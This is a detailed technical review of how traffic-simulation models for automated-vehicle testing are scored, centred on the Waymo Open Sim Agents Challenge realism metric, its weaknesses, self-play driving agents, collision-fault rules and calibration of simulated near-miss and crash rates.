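*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced the challenge. Its scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Waymo's own vehicles recorded. A simulator receives a map and about one second of everyone's movements, and must continue the scene for 8 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. It produces 32 of these continuations, called rollouts, for each scene. Each rollout covers up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, including Waymo's own car. The test set has 44,920 scenes, and Waymo withholds what happened after the first second.

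The rules require a closed loop with an update before every step. The part of the model that drives the automated car must also be separate from the part that moves everyone else, so that a developer could put new driving software into the same simulated traffic. Frequent updates are hard for models trained in open loop. Montali and colleagues adapted one such path predictor, Wayformer, which scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second but only 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second. Each new plan starts from the model's own slightly wrong position, which may be why replanning more often lowered the score.

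Entrants run their own simulations and upload only the resulting paths, so Waymo cannot automatically check that they followed these rules. In 2023 the organisers read the teams' reports instead. One team predicted whole 8-second futures at once and redrew any that contained a collision. This method also removes collisions that the automated car caused, so the car would look safer than it is.

### From a histogram to a score

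The current rules, on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, list ten features in three groups: motion, interaction between road users, and adherence to the map. For each feature and road user, the evaluation sorts the simulated values into bins and finds the bin that contains the logged value, the one from the real recording. The share of simulated values in that bin is the likelihood of the logged value:

likelihood = (values in the bin + 0.1) / (all values + 0.1 × number of bins)

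The added 0.1 prevents a likelihood of zero, whose logarithm would be undefined.

For example, the TTC of one vehicle at one moment is sorted into ten bins. If the simulated TTC falls in the same bin as the logged one in 8 of the 32 rollouts, the likelihood is 8.1 / 33, or 0.245. If it falls in that bin in none of the rollouts, the likelihood is 0.1 / 33, or 0.003.

The evaluation averages the logarithms of the likelihoods over time and takes the exponential of the result. If the two cases above were two moments in the same recording, the combined value would be √(0.245 × 0.003), or 0.027, compared with 0.124 for an ordinary average. A model's score therefore drops sharply if the real driver does something that none of its rollouts contains.

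The official calculation also does not use the time at which each value occurred. It pools the 80 time steps of all 32 rollouts, so each road user has one histogram of 2,560 values per feature. Montali and colleagues chose this so that a model would not have to reproduce a behaviour at exactly the recorded moment. A bin with a quarter of the values has a likelihood of 0.25, and an empty bin has one of 0.00004. If the logged TTC falls in the quarter-full bin for 79 steps and in the empty bin for one, the vehicle's TTC score is 0.22 instead of 0.25.

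Collisions and road departures are yes-or-no features, with one value per rollout. If the real car did not collide and the simulated car collides in one of 32 rollouts, the likelihood is about 31/32, or 0.97.

The realism score is the weighted sum of the ten feature scores, averaged over scenes. *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) gives the 2025 weights. The table applies them to the paper's model, SMART-R1, which ranked first when it was submitted.

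| Feature | Weight | SMART-R1's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.3867 | 0.0193 |
| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.4078 | 0.0204 |
| Turning speed | 0.05 | 0.5215 | 0.0261 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.05 | 0.6614 | 0.0331 |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.10 | 0.3917 | 0.0392 |
| Collision (yes or no) | 0.25 | 0.9709 | 0.2427 |
| TTC, vehicles only | 0.10 | 0.8303 | 0.0830 |
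| Distance to road edge | 0.05 | 0.6820 | 0.0341 |
| Off the road (yes or no) | 0.25 | 0.9554 | 0.2388 |
| Red-light violation, vehicles only (yes or no) | 0.05 | 0.9817 | 0.0491 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.7858 |

Collisions and road departures supply 61% of SMART-R1's total score. A simulator in which all road users stop after the first second would also score well on both, because stationary cars hit nothing and stay on the road. These two features and the red-light feature could together give it a score of up to 0.55.

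TTC, the feature closest to a near-miss measure, hardly separates good models from bad ones. In the 2023 results, a baseline that placed every road user at almost the same spot scored 0.734 for TTC, while the best entry scored 0.832 and a copy of the recording scored 0.881. The evaluation calculates TTC only for a road user that is following another, and most are probably not following anyone at any given moment. Road users without a TTC would then all share a bin, and any model could match them.

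### One recorded future per scene

Montali and colleagues define a realistic simulator as one that produces the same distribution of behaviour as real traffic. But each recorded scene has only one future, so nobody can say how other human drivers would have continued from the same starting point. The challenge therefore scores a simulator by how likely the recorded future is among its 32 simulated ones. Montali and colleagues preferred this to comparing distributions across the whole dataset, which was not very sensitive in their experiments.

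This approach compares real and simulated drivers in the same circumstances, such as waiting at a junction with a 3-second gap ahead, so differences in available gaps cannot distort the result. It also rewards models for covering several possibilities. Wayformer scored 11% higher with 32 varied rollouts than with its most likely path repeated 32 times. Displacement error ranks the 2023 entries differently. The winner, MVTE, had a higher realism score than MTR+++ (0.645 against 0.608) despite a larger average displacement error (3.86 metres against 2.13 metres).

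The score is still a poor guide to how often events occur. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 drivers has a near-miss, that this driver can't be identified from the scene, and that TTC has only two bins, near-miss and no near-miss. For simplicity, assume also that each vehicle stays in one bin throughout and that each scene has one scored vehicle.

| Model's near-miss rate | Average likelihood of the logged value | Contribution to the realism score |
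|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9990 | 0.0999 |
| 0.1%, the same as human drivers | 0.9980 | 0.0998 |
| 1% | 0.9890 | 0.0989 |

A model that never has a near-miss scores best, even against one that matches the human near-miss rate exactly, because the evaluation averages likelihoods over scenes. If it averaged their logarithms, as negative log-likelihood does, the model that matches the human rate would score best. A model with ten times as many near-misses as human drivers loses only 0.0009.

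Pooling over time also means that even a perfect copy of the recording can score below 1. If a car brakes steadily from 15 metres per second to a stop and passes through six speed bins, each bin holds a sixth of the values. The copy's speed score is then 1/6, and no other set of rollouts could do better. A car that waits at a red light throughout can score 1. In the 2023 results, the recorded driving scored 0.561 for speed and 0.722 overall, which Montali and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit.

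### Yearly versions and the leaderboard

Waymo has changed the calculation several times, and it keeps a separate leaderboard for each year. The 2023 version had nine features and gave double weight to collisions and road departures. In December 2023 Waymo corrected how it detected these two events, which raised most scores. The 2025 version added the red-light feature and restricted TTC to vehicles. Waymo has also smoothed its estimates of speed and acceleration and replaced the rectangles in its collision check with rounded shapes, which fit real vehicles better.

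Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable. SMART-R1's score of 0.7858 is higher than the 0.722 that the recorded human driving received in 2023, but this does not show that its driving is more humanlike. Its score for turning acceleration alone, 0.66, also exceeds the 0.49 that a perfect copy of the recorded driving received under the older calculation.

The published models that Pei and colleagues compare under the 2025 rules score between 0.7814 and 0.7858. The runner-up, TrajTok, is 0.0006 behind SMART-R1. Because collisions have a weight of 0.25 in the score, that gap equals the effect of one additional collision in about 400 simulated vehicle paths, all else being equal.

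SMART-R1 is an example of how teams gain these last few thousandths. It picks each road user's next short movement from a fixed list, much as a language model picks the next word. Pei and colleagues first trained it to imitate the recordings, then trained it in simulation with the official realism score as the reward and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They finished with another round of imitation. Its realism score was about 0.0012 higher than that of a version with only imitation training, and about 60% of the gain came from fewer errors on the off-road feature. Its scores for speed and distance to other road users, which are the furthest from perfect, did not improve.

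### A rule-based simulator

Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, entered SUMO in the 2024 version of the challenge. SUMO is an open-source traffic simulator with hand-written formulas for following a car, changing lane and yielding at junctions. It has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, while the learned models have millions.

| 2024 version | SUMO | SMART, the best model in the comparison |
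|---|---|---|
| Realism score | 0.6532 | 0.7511 |
| Motion | 0.3294 | 0.4445 |
| Interaction | 0.7153 | 0.8053 |
| Map | 0.7585 | 0.8571 |
| Displacement error of the closest rollout | 5.83 m | 1.54 m |

Liang reports that SUMO reaches 86.9% of the best score. This percentage makes SUMO look closer to SMART than it is, because even random driving scored 0.454 in a separate test with nine features. With that score as the baseline, SUMO is about two thirds of the way from random driving to SMART, although the two tests used different scenes.

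Part of SUMO's deficit comes from the test setup rather than its driving rules. Liang had to convert Waymo's maps into SUMO's road format, which has no driveways, and to freeze most vehicles that were off the converted roads. The recordings do not give the drivers' destinations, so a search algorithm chose the routes, with a preference for main roads. SUMO scores lower when its driver goes straight on where the real driver turned right, and the large displacement error suggests that such mismatches happened often. Liang also drew many of the driver parameters, such as reaction time and braking, at random from assumed ranges instead of estimating them from the recordings, so a better calibrated SUMO might score higher.

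Liang also ran the simulators for 60 seconds. SUMO and SMART had similar collision rates, 0.47% and 0.35%, but SMART's vehicles left the road almost three times as often as SUMO's (2.06% against 0.73%). TrafficBots, another learned model, had a collision rate of 25%. It had scored higher than SUMO on the 8-second test, so a good score on that test does not guarantee stable traffic over a minute.

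### Errors in the recordings

Cornelisse gives the most detailed critique in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. In 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Because the recordings show ordinary driving, Cornelisse considers the collisions almost certainly errors in the data, such as detected outlines that overlap although the vehicles never touched. Some of the road departures may be real, such as when a driver pulls into a driveway missing from the map. A comparison with independent recordings from Phoenix also raises doubts about Waymo's recordings of ordinary driving.

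Since the score measures agreement with the recording, a model that drives correctly loses points wherever the recording wrongly shows a collision. Cornelisse tested this with an exact copy of the recorded driving, but with every collision and road departure switched off. This copy scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

The size of this penalty is uncertain. Cornelisse's figure for a full copy of the recorded driving, 0.820, comes from a different set of scenes, chosen because they contained no collisions or road departures. With weights of 0.25 each, the error rates above would lower the error-free driver's score by about 0.05 (0.25 × 0.042 + 0.25 × 0.163), or half the difference between 0.82 and 0.72. The rest may come from the choice of scenes and of scored road users. The leaderboard position is also approximate, because the entries were scored on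 test scenes and the error-free driver on training scenes.

The full copy also has an advantage over any real entrant because it contains the errors themselves. A simulator can reproduce only errors that can be predicted from the first second, such as two parked cars whose outlines already overlap. The arithmetic for random errors is the same as in the near-miss example. If 4% of recorded paths have an unpredictable false collision, a model that never collides averages a likelihood of 0.96, while one that collides in a random 4% of its rollouts averages 0.92. The errors lower everyone's score, but the unpredictable ones give developers no reason to make their simulated drivers crash.

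Cornelisse's other experiments examine the score's yes-or-no treatment of collisions. Starting from perfect copies with a score of 0.82, Cornelisse added one collision to each of the 32 rollouts, and the score fell by the full collision weight of 0.25, to 0.57. When Cornelisse instead added collisions at more and more moments of a single rollout, the score hardly changed, because one rollout in 32 can lower it by at most 0.25 / 32, or 0.008. A light touch therefore lowers the score as much as hitting a whole queue of cars, although severity matters to someone testing an automated car in simulated traffic.

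The bins also make the likelihood jump at their edges. If one bin ends at a TTC of 2 seconds, logged values of 1.99 and 2.01 can have very different likelihoods, although the situations are practically identical. Cornelisse recommends smoother estimates, and separate tests for safety and for resemblance to human driving. These tests would include direct measurements of how drivers accept gaps and yield to each other.

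### The effect of the scene on the score

The same model can score differently in different traffic, partly because the highest achievable score falls as the recorded values become more varied. A car in a queue may stay 2 to 3 metres behind the next one for 8 seconds, so a copy of its path has all its distances in one or two bins and scores between 0.5 and 1 on distance to the nearest object. On a quieter street, that distance may vary between 1 and 20 metres as the car passes parked vehicles, and a perfect copy scores much lower. Dense traffic tends to lower the collision score, however, because a small error in position is more likely to cause contact.

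Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, applied the score to recordings from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore and warned against comparing scores between cities. In Singapore, the recorded driving scored 0.8056 after they converted it into the fixed set of movements available to their model. A model that scores 0.77 there is therefore close to the limit, but a model with the same score in another city may not be.

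Scores depend on the choice of scenes even within Waymo's data. SMART-R1 scored 0.7858 on the test set and 0.7746 on a 2% sample of the validation set. The 0.011 difference is more than twice the range of all the published 2025 scores that Pei and colleagues compare. Two models can be ranked only if they ran on the same scenes, and a result on a small sample is weak evidence of a model's leaderboard position.

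### Road users that the score leaves out

A simulator has to move up to 128 road users, but the score covers only 2 to 8 per scene, including the Waymo car that recorded it, according to *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Scored road users must remain visible for long enough, which favours those near the recording car. A simulated car at the edge of the scene can stop for no reason without affecting the score, as long as it doesn't disturb a scored road user.

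Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, describe a further problem caused by what the sensors miss. A driver may brake for an obstacle hidden from the recording car, so in the data the driver's car slows down on an empty road. A model trained on such recordings may learn to brake without cause. In one example, the recorded car slowed down and disappeared from view after about 4 seconds. In the CAT-K simulation, the car also slowed down, then stopped in the middle of the road with nothing in front of it. With a corrected version of the simulator, it kept driving. CAT-K scored higher for the scene, at 0.6120 compared with 0.5103 for the corrected version.

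The researchers take this as evidence that the score favours imitation over sensible driving. But they selected this one example, and the real driver did slow down. A simulator has no information about an obstacle that nobody recorded, and whether the simulated car should slow down or drive on depends on how often such hidden causes occur.

Their correction method, CRAFT, works on any simulator of this kind. A second network, trained on labelled examples of collisions, red-light violations, unexplained stops and similar faults, rates the simulator's possible next moves, and CRAFT makes the badly rated ones less likely. This reduced violations but lowered the realism score from 0.7647 to 0.7189, which the researchers describe as a trade-off for more reasonable behaviour.

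The reported displacement errors suggest another cause for the fall in the score. For CAT-K alone, the average error was 3.88 metres, and the closest of the 32 rollouts was off by 1.99 metres. With CRAFT, the average was 3.55 metres and the closest rollout was off by 3.34 metres. Since the closest rollout with CRAFT is hardly better than the average, the rollouts must be nearly identical. The challenge deliberately gives lower scores to models that always predict the same future, so much of the fall may come from this loss of variety and not from safer driving. Models that learn by driving among copies of themselves raise the same question of how to weigh the score against the collision rate.

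### Comparing everyone who moves

Wang and colleagues propose a second evaluation alongside the official one. It covers all moving road users and leaves out stationary ones, whose outlines often overlap in the recordings. For speed, turning speed and distance to the nearest road user, it pools the values from all simulated scenes in one histogram and the recorded values in another, then calculates the Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence) between the two. It also counts the road users and scenes with a collision or a road departure, and the scenes with a traffic-signal violation.

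| | Recorded driving | CAT-K | CAT-K with CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between speed distributions | 0 | 0.0102 | 0.0092 |
| Distance between turning-speed distributions | 0 | 0.0296 | 0.0220 |
| Distance between nearest-road-user distributions | 0 | 0.0053 | 0.0069 |
| Moving road users with a collision | 0.56% | 3.41% | 2.46% |
| Scenes with a collision | 5.2% | 15.7% | 10.8% |
| Moving road users that leave the road | 1.59% | 2.54% | 2.26% |
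| Scenes with a traffic-signal violation | 20.7% | 36.5% | 26.6% |

CAT-K's moving road users collide about six times as often as those in the recordings, and CRAFT's more than four times as often. This is not apparent from the realism score, because models of this type have a collision score of 0.97 on the leaderboard, which sounds almost perfect.

Zero is the wrong target for some of the rates in the table, because even the recorded driving has a signal violation in a fifth of the scenes. A car counts as violating the signal if it stays stopped when its light is green, so a driver waiting for a queue to move probably counts too. A simulator with no violations under this definition would have to clear its queues faster than people do.

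The three distribution distances are harder to interpret. The recorded driving scores 0 because the evaluation compares it with itself, so it provides no noise floor. Without one, it is unclear whether a change from 0.0102 to 0.0092 is meaningful, especially as the researchers used only 2% of the validation scenes, or about 880. None of the three features directly measures near-misses, gap acceptance or lane changes.

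Pooling all scenes also loses the main advantage of the official score, which compares simulated and real drivers in the same situation. Errors in different places can then cancel out, so a simulator whose drivers are too fast in town and too slow on the motorway could still have the right overall distribution of speeds. Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, make a related objection to comparing a simulated scene with the entire validation set. Because slow traffic dominates that set, even a perfectly simulated fast scene looks unrealistic, while a trivial model can score misleadingly well.

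Their alternative is meant for long simulations, in which road users enter and leave and no longer correspond to anyone in the recording. They cut the simulation into short segments, use a neural network to find the recorded scenes most similar to each one, and compare the segment with those. Siebinga's thesis used much the same method with German motorway recordings. The new measure correlates more closely with the standard metrics (0.83) than the older method of comparing with all scenes does (0.74). This is only indirect evidence of its quality, because the standard metrics have the weaknesses described above. The result also depends on how the network measures similarity. If it matches scenes partly by how the simulated cars move, a simulation with too many hard-braking drivers will be compared with recorded scenes that contain a lot of hard braking, and the measure may miss the error.

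## Self-play drivers: when the realism score and the collision rate disagree

In self-play, a driving model learns mostly by trial and error, with copies of it driving all the vehicles in a simulated scene. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained drivers this way and used 30 minutes of recorded driving to keep them close to human behaviour. These drivers had a lower realism score than SMART, the imitation model from the Waymo challenge, but caused less than half as many collisions with recorded traffic.

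The case for self-play is that it reduces crashes. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, note that the top two entries in Waymo's 2024 challenge collided in 5–6% of scenes, although the recorded drivers rarely or never did. Their own self-play drivers, which did not learn from human movements, reached their destinations in 99.8% of cases, and only 0.44% collided. But they drove among copies of themselves, and copies can learn habits that work only because every other car shares them, such as crossing a junction at full speed with half a metre to spare.

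### Thirty minutes of human driving

In the 2026 study, each simulated driver starts where a recorded driver started and must reach that driver's last recorded position. The simulated driver gains 1 point for getting within 2 metres of that position and loses 1 point for a collision or for leaving the road.

Before self-play begins, a separate network learns to predict a recorded driver's next movement from 200 recordings of 9 seconds each, or 30 minutes in total. Cornelisse and colleagues call this network the anchor. During self-play, they add a penalty for departing from it to the quantity that training minimises:

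loss = self-play loss + 0.075 × average of Σ h(a) ln(h(a) / p(a))

Here h(a) is the probability that the anchor gives to movement a, and p(a) is the probability that the self-play driver gives to it. The sum runs over all possible movements, and the average covers the situations that the driver meets in simulation. Suppose the anchor gives braking a probability of 80% and driving on 20%. If the self-play driver gives each 50%, the sum is 0.19. If it gives braking only 1%, the sum is 3.19. The penalty is therefore small when the driver's probabilities differ moderately from the anchor's, and large when the driver almost never does what people usually do.

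The anchor drives poorly on its own. In replayed traffic, it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes. The program gets its skill from 20 billion steps of self-play, equal to about 63 years of driving, and the anchor influences which of many workable driving styles the program learns.

The 30-minute figure covers only human movements. Maps, starting positions, starting speeds and goals came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. With the same 30-minute anchor, the at-fault collision rate fell from 14% after training on 10 scenes to 0.7% after training on 50,000.

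The 30 minutes also come only from Waymo's own cars, driven by experts. Cornelisse and colleagues left out the surrounding vehicles because their tracks contain more errors. The anchor may therefore reproduce the habits of professional test drivers rather than those of ordinary drivers.

### Two measures and two rankings

| | SMART | Self-play with anchor | Self-play without anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
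| Human driving imitated | 52 days | 30 minutes | None |
| Realism score | 0.755 | 0.725 | 0.680 |
| At-fault collisions with replayed traffic | 1.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |

The realism score measures how closely simulated traffic moves like the recorded traffic when the model drives everyone in the scene. The collision rate measures how often the Waymo car hits other vehicles in log replay, where the model drives only that car and the others move exactly as they did in the recording.

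The realism score and the collision rate can disagree because collisions have a limited effect on the score. When SMART drives every vehicle, 6% of its runs end in a collision, compared with less than 1.5% for the anchored driver. The collision feature has a weight of 0.25, so this difference of at least 4.5 percentage points adds only about 0.01 to the anchored driver's score. SMART still scores 0.03 higher, so it must gain about 0.04 on other features. The unanchored driver loses most on speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object, which have little to do with whether it crashes.

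The difference in driving style between SMART and the anchored driver may be larger than the 0.03 gap in their scores suggests. Unlike SMART, the self-play drivers are given the recorded driver's final position, which should raise their scores.

*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found a similar disagreement in models that control the traffic around an automated car. When that car left its recorded path, the MTR model had fewer collisions with it and fewer moments of low time to collision (TTC) than CTG, but MTR also had larger displacement error and less realistic motion. Fine-tuning SMART with CAT-K improved its realism but slightly worsened its reactions.

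A lower collision rate can still be far above the human rate. At 0.7% per nine-second scene, the anchored driver causes a collision about once every 21 minutes. The earlier study by Cornelisse and colleagues cites an estimate of one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco, which is one every 620 hours at 40 km/h. Part of this difference comes from log replay.

### The right road at the wrong pace

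The self-play reward makes drivers hurry because it loses 1% of its value with each 0.1-second step. Reaching the goal is worth 0.68 points after 38 steps, 0.53 after 64, and 0.40 after 90, the full length of a recording. On average, the unanchored driver finished in 38 steps and the anchored one in 64. Even the anchored driver needed only 6.4 seconds for a journey that took the recorded driver up to 9.

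Cornelisse and colleagues split the displacement error into a sideways error, which measures route, and an along-road error, which measures pace. At each moment, they find the point on the recorded path nearest to the simulated car. The sideways error is the car's distance from that point. The along-road error is the distance along the path between that point and the recorded driver's position at the same moment. A car on the recorded path but 15 metres too far ahead has a sideways error of 0 and an along-road error of 15 metres.

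| Average error | With anchor | Without anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Along the road | 5.56 m | 13.33 m |
| Sideways | 1.27 m | 2.39 m |
| Ordinary displacement error | 5.93 m | 14.07 m |

Both drivers roughly follow the human route, which is easier when they know the destination, and most of their error is in timing. The along-road figure does not show whether a car is early or late, but the short journeys and the researchers' videos show that the unanchored driver goes much too fast. The anchor reduces the along-road error by 58% and the sideways error by 47%, but timing is still the anchored driver's largest error.

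In a gap-acceptance test, a simulated car that reaches a junction two seconds early meets a different gap from the one the human driver was offered, so the analyst has to compare acceptance curves rather than individual decisions.

### Deciding who caused a collision

Cornelisse and colleagues blame the simulated car for a collision if it was moving towards the other vehicle and that vehicle was in front of it at impact. This excludes collisions in which a replayed car hits the simulated one from behind or from the side, including some that the simulated car provoked, for example by cutting in sharply.

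Other studies assign fault differently. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts the tested car as at fault unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues, 2026) assigns fault to the vehicle behind, or to both if neither is clearly behind. Suppose a replayed car drives into the side of a moving simulated car at a junction. The simulated car is not at fault under the earlier rule, at fault under the *AETHER* rule, and jointly at fault under the rule of Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues. At-fault rates from different studies are therefore not comparable.

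To measure the effect of log replay, Li and colleagues ran four automated driving systems through the same 656 episodes twice, once with replayed traffic and once with traffic that brakes when something blocks its way. Collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 to 9. Of the 195 under replay, 98% were rear-end collisions and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car, so most were artefacts of replay. *Apollo World* (2026) similarly reports that reactive traffic removed 87% of replay collisions in ordinary scenes and 94% in dangerous ones.

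At-fault collisions in the AETHER test rose from 113 to 139, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result is too weak to support the claim in Li and colleagues' abstract that replay under-counts the collisions a car causes. It does support using the at-fault rate instead of the total when the traffic is replayed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their reactive traffic behaves like real drivers.

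### The 200 hardest scenes

In many Waymo recordings, the car doesn't have to deal with any other road users. To find more demanding cases, Cornelisse and colleagues took 10,000 held-out scenes, counted how often the Waymo car's recorded path crossed those of other road users, and kept the 200 scenes with the most crossings. They ran each driver ten times in every scene. The reactive traffic in the table follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its desired speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

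| 200 hardest scenes | SMART | Self-play with 30-minute anchor | Self-play without anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | 2.7% | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| All collisions, replayed traffic | 5.4% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| At-fault collisions, reactive traffic | Not tested | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| All collisions, reactive traffic | Not tested | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Goal reached without collision or road departure, replayed traffic | 43% | 93% | 91% |

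With larger anchors of 3 and 30 hours, the anchored drivers' at-fault rate with replayed traffic was 2.8% and 2.1%. SMART's rate was the same as theirs, and their advantage over unanchored self-play fell from a factor of three to a factor of two. These figures contradict Cornelisse and colleagues' claim that the anchored drivers still beat SMART and unanchored self-play by the same margins as before. SMART's low success rate is weak evidence against it, because it is not given the goal.

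More than half of the anchored driver's collisions with replayed traffic were not its fault. Reactive traffic removed few of them, unlike in the AETHER test. An IDM car brakes for a vehicle ahead in its lane, which prevents rear-end collisions but probably not collisions between vehicles on crossing paths, and the researchers chose these scenes for their crossing paths.

The two self-play drivers also differed less in reactive traffic (2.8% against 3.8%) than in replay (2.6% against 4.9%). Some of the anchor's apparent safety benefit may therefore come from replay, which favours drivers that stay close to the recorded path, as in the Californian merging test.

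A rate from such a subset applies only to the scenes that the filter selects. If the anchored driver's at-fault rate is 0.7% across all 10,000 scenes, the driver causes about 70 collisions in one run through them. At a rate of 2.6%, about 5 of those 70 happen in the 200 hardest scenes. The filter selects scenes that are more dangerous than average, but it misses over 90% of the collisions.

The crossing count also partly reflects how busy a junction was, because two paths can cross even if the vehicles passed the spot seconds apart. A driver who waits for a gap throughout the nine seconds may cross nobody's path, so the subset favours scenes in which the human driver went. Like the highD selection of completed lane changes, it leaves out many decisions to wait.

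The published margins of error, about 0.4 percentage points for the at-fault rates, are also too narrow. They match what 2,000 independent runs would give, but the runs cover only 200 scenes, ten runs each. If the ten runs of a scene tended to end the same way, the margin would be about 1.1 points.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) selects hard scenes with a broader score that combines the number of crossing paths, hard manoeuvres, nearby traffic, distance to the goal and the time the recorded car spent at a TTC below 3 seconds. It compares drivers on the 1,000 highest-scoring scenes and on 1,000 random ones, using IDM traffic and a separate benchmark score from 0 to 100. A rule-based planner called PDM beat a self-play driver on the random scenes, 63.9 to 58.1, but lost on the hard ones, 24.1 to 45.1, so the choice of scenes can reverse a ranking. The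 choice of traffic can also affect a score. On the hard scenes, the self-play driver scored 59.5 among cars trained in the same way and 37.1 among replayed ones.

Selecting scenes by low TTC also selects moments when people drove unusually close to each other, so a model's near-miss rate needs to be compared with the human rate in the same scenes.

### How hard the cars hit

Cornelisse and colleagues also estimated the change in speed (Δv) that each at-fault collision would cause, a common indicator of injury risk. They estimated each vehicle's weight from its size. Their formula gives a Δv of 5.5 metres per second for each of two equally heavy cars that collide at a closing speed of 10 metres per second.

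| At-fault collisions in hard scenes | With anchor | Without anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 53 | 91 |
| Mean Δv | 1.71 m/s | 2.09 m/s |
| Largest Δv | 8.09 m/s | 13.71 m/s |
| Δv above 5 mph (2.2 m/s) | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| Δv above 15 mph (6.7 m/s) | 7.5% | 14.3% |

The researchers have only weak evidence for their conclusion that anchoring makes collisions less severe as well as rarer. The percentages in the last row correspond to 4 of 53 collisions and 13 of 91, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 29% of the time. Since each scene ran ten times, the 53 collisions could come from as few as six scenes. The share above 5 mph is nearly the same for both drivers.

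The means do not fit the percentages either. For the anchored driver, the percentages imply that 48 collisions exceeded 1 mph, 29 of them exceeded 5 mph and 4 exceeded 15 mph. Even if every collision except the largest were only just above the highest threshold it exceeded, the mean would be 1.75 metres per second, but the published mean is 1.71. The unanchored driver's figures conflict in the same way, by a smaller amount. Either the means and the percentages cover different sets of collisions, or one of them contains an error.

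It is safer to judge the drivers on collision frequency and severity together. In roughly equal numbers of runs, the unanchored driver had 13 collisions above 15 mph and the anchored one had 4. Even if all the runs were independent, the evidence for a difference would be borderline (p ≈ 0.05).

### Distances between lists of numbers

Qiu and colleagues also trained drivers by self-play, for motorways and without recorded human movements, but judged their realism differently. Their simulator, PHASE, controls both cars and articulated lorries. They passed 33,398 trajectories from private recordings of real motorway driving, along with simulated ones, through part of a neural network trained to forecast traffic. The network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and produces similar lists for trajectories that it treats as similar.

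The researchers then measured how far the simulated embeddings, as a group, were from the real ones. The Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of the two groups, was 5.52 for PHASE and 6.35 for IDM. The energy distance was 0.0186 for PHASE and 0.0233 for IDM. Changing the settings of a third measure did not alter the ranking.

Measured with this network's embeddings, PHASE is closer to the recordings than IDM is, but these results do not show why. A Fréchet distance of 5.52 has no unit such as seconds or metres, and the 13% improvement could come from smoother braking, more natural lane changes or better speeds, while the time gaps stayed wrong. Rare events such as near-misses hardly affect an average or a spread. If the forecasting network gives almost the same embedding to a safe merge and a dangerously tight one, no distance between embeddings can separate them.

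Qiu and colleagues also don't report a noise floor. They could give the distances a scale by altering the real trajectories in a known way, such as by shortening every time gap by half a second, and reporting how much the distance grows. Nobody else can run these checks on the recordings because they are private. But Qiu and colleagues also tested PHASE on 512 scenes from exiD, the public German motorway recordings, where it reached its goals without causing a collision in 96.3% of cases. Other researchers could use those recordings to compare time gaps and accepted gaps directly.

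## Near-misses and crashes in simulated traffic

Self-play drivers and imitation models both crash far more often than people do. Henry Liu's research group at the University of Michigan has tried to build simulated traffic in which near-misses and crashes occur as often as on real roads. An automated vehicle's crash rate in this traffic would then show how safe it is. If the simulated drivers leave larger gaps than people do, the vehicle meets fewer dangerous situations and looks safer than it is. The group's simulators come within 4% of real crash rates, but only because the researchers adjusted them to match those rates.

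### Small errors on a long motorway drive

In *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) simulated motorway traffic using the frequencies of actions in human driving data. The data came from two Michigan programmes that had equipped cars with sensors and recorded everyday driving. The researchers used about 8,200 hours of driving at 20 to 40 metres per second (72 to 144 km/h), in daylight and on dry roads. For each combination of speed, distance to the vehicle ahead and difference in speed, they tabulated how often drivers braked or accelerated by each amount. A simulated driver in the same situation chooses one of these actions at random, with the recorded frequencies as probabilities. Four similar tables give the probability of a lane change in different surroundings.

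In the simulator, cars keep a constant speed while changing lane, and a driver with no vehicle ahead never changes lane. The second simplification rules out some of the courteous behaviour that Srinivasan and colleagues looked for in California, because a driver in an otherwise empty lane cannot move over for a merging car.

The frequencies also contain small errors that build up over time. Suppose that every second, 1% of the drivers who are not tailgating start to do so, and 4% of the tailgaters drop back. In the long run, 1 / (1 + 4) = 20% of drivers are tailgating. If the tables give 3% instead of 4%, a simulation that starts with 20% of drivers tailgating has 20.2% after one second, but almost 25% after two minutes. An 8-second test like the Waymo challenge would hardly reveal the error.

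To correct this drift, Yan and colleagues treat driving as a Markov chain, a process in which the next situation depends only on the present one. They calculate the share of time simulated vehicles would spend in each situation in the long run, then adjust the action probabilities until these shares match the recordings. In the example, either raising 3% back to 4% or lowering 1% to 0.75% would restore the recorded share of 20% tailgaters. With the second correction, however, each tailgater would stay close for 33 seconds on average instead of 25. Matching the recorded speeds and following distances therefore shows that the correction worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the simulated drivers react as people do.

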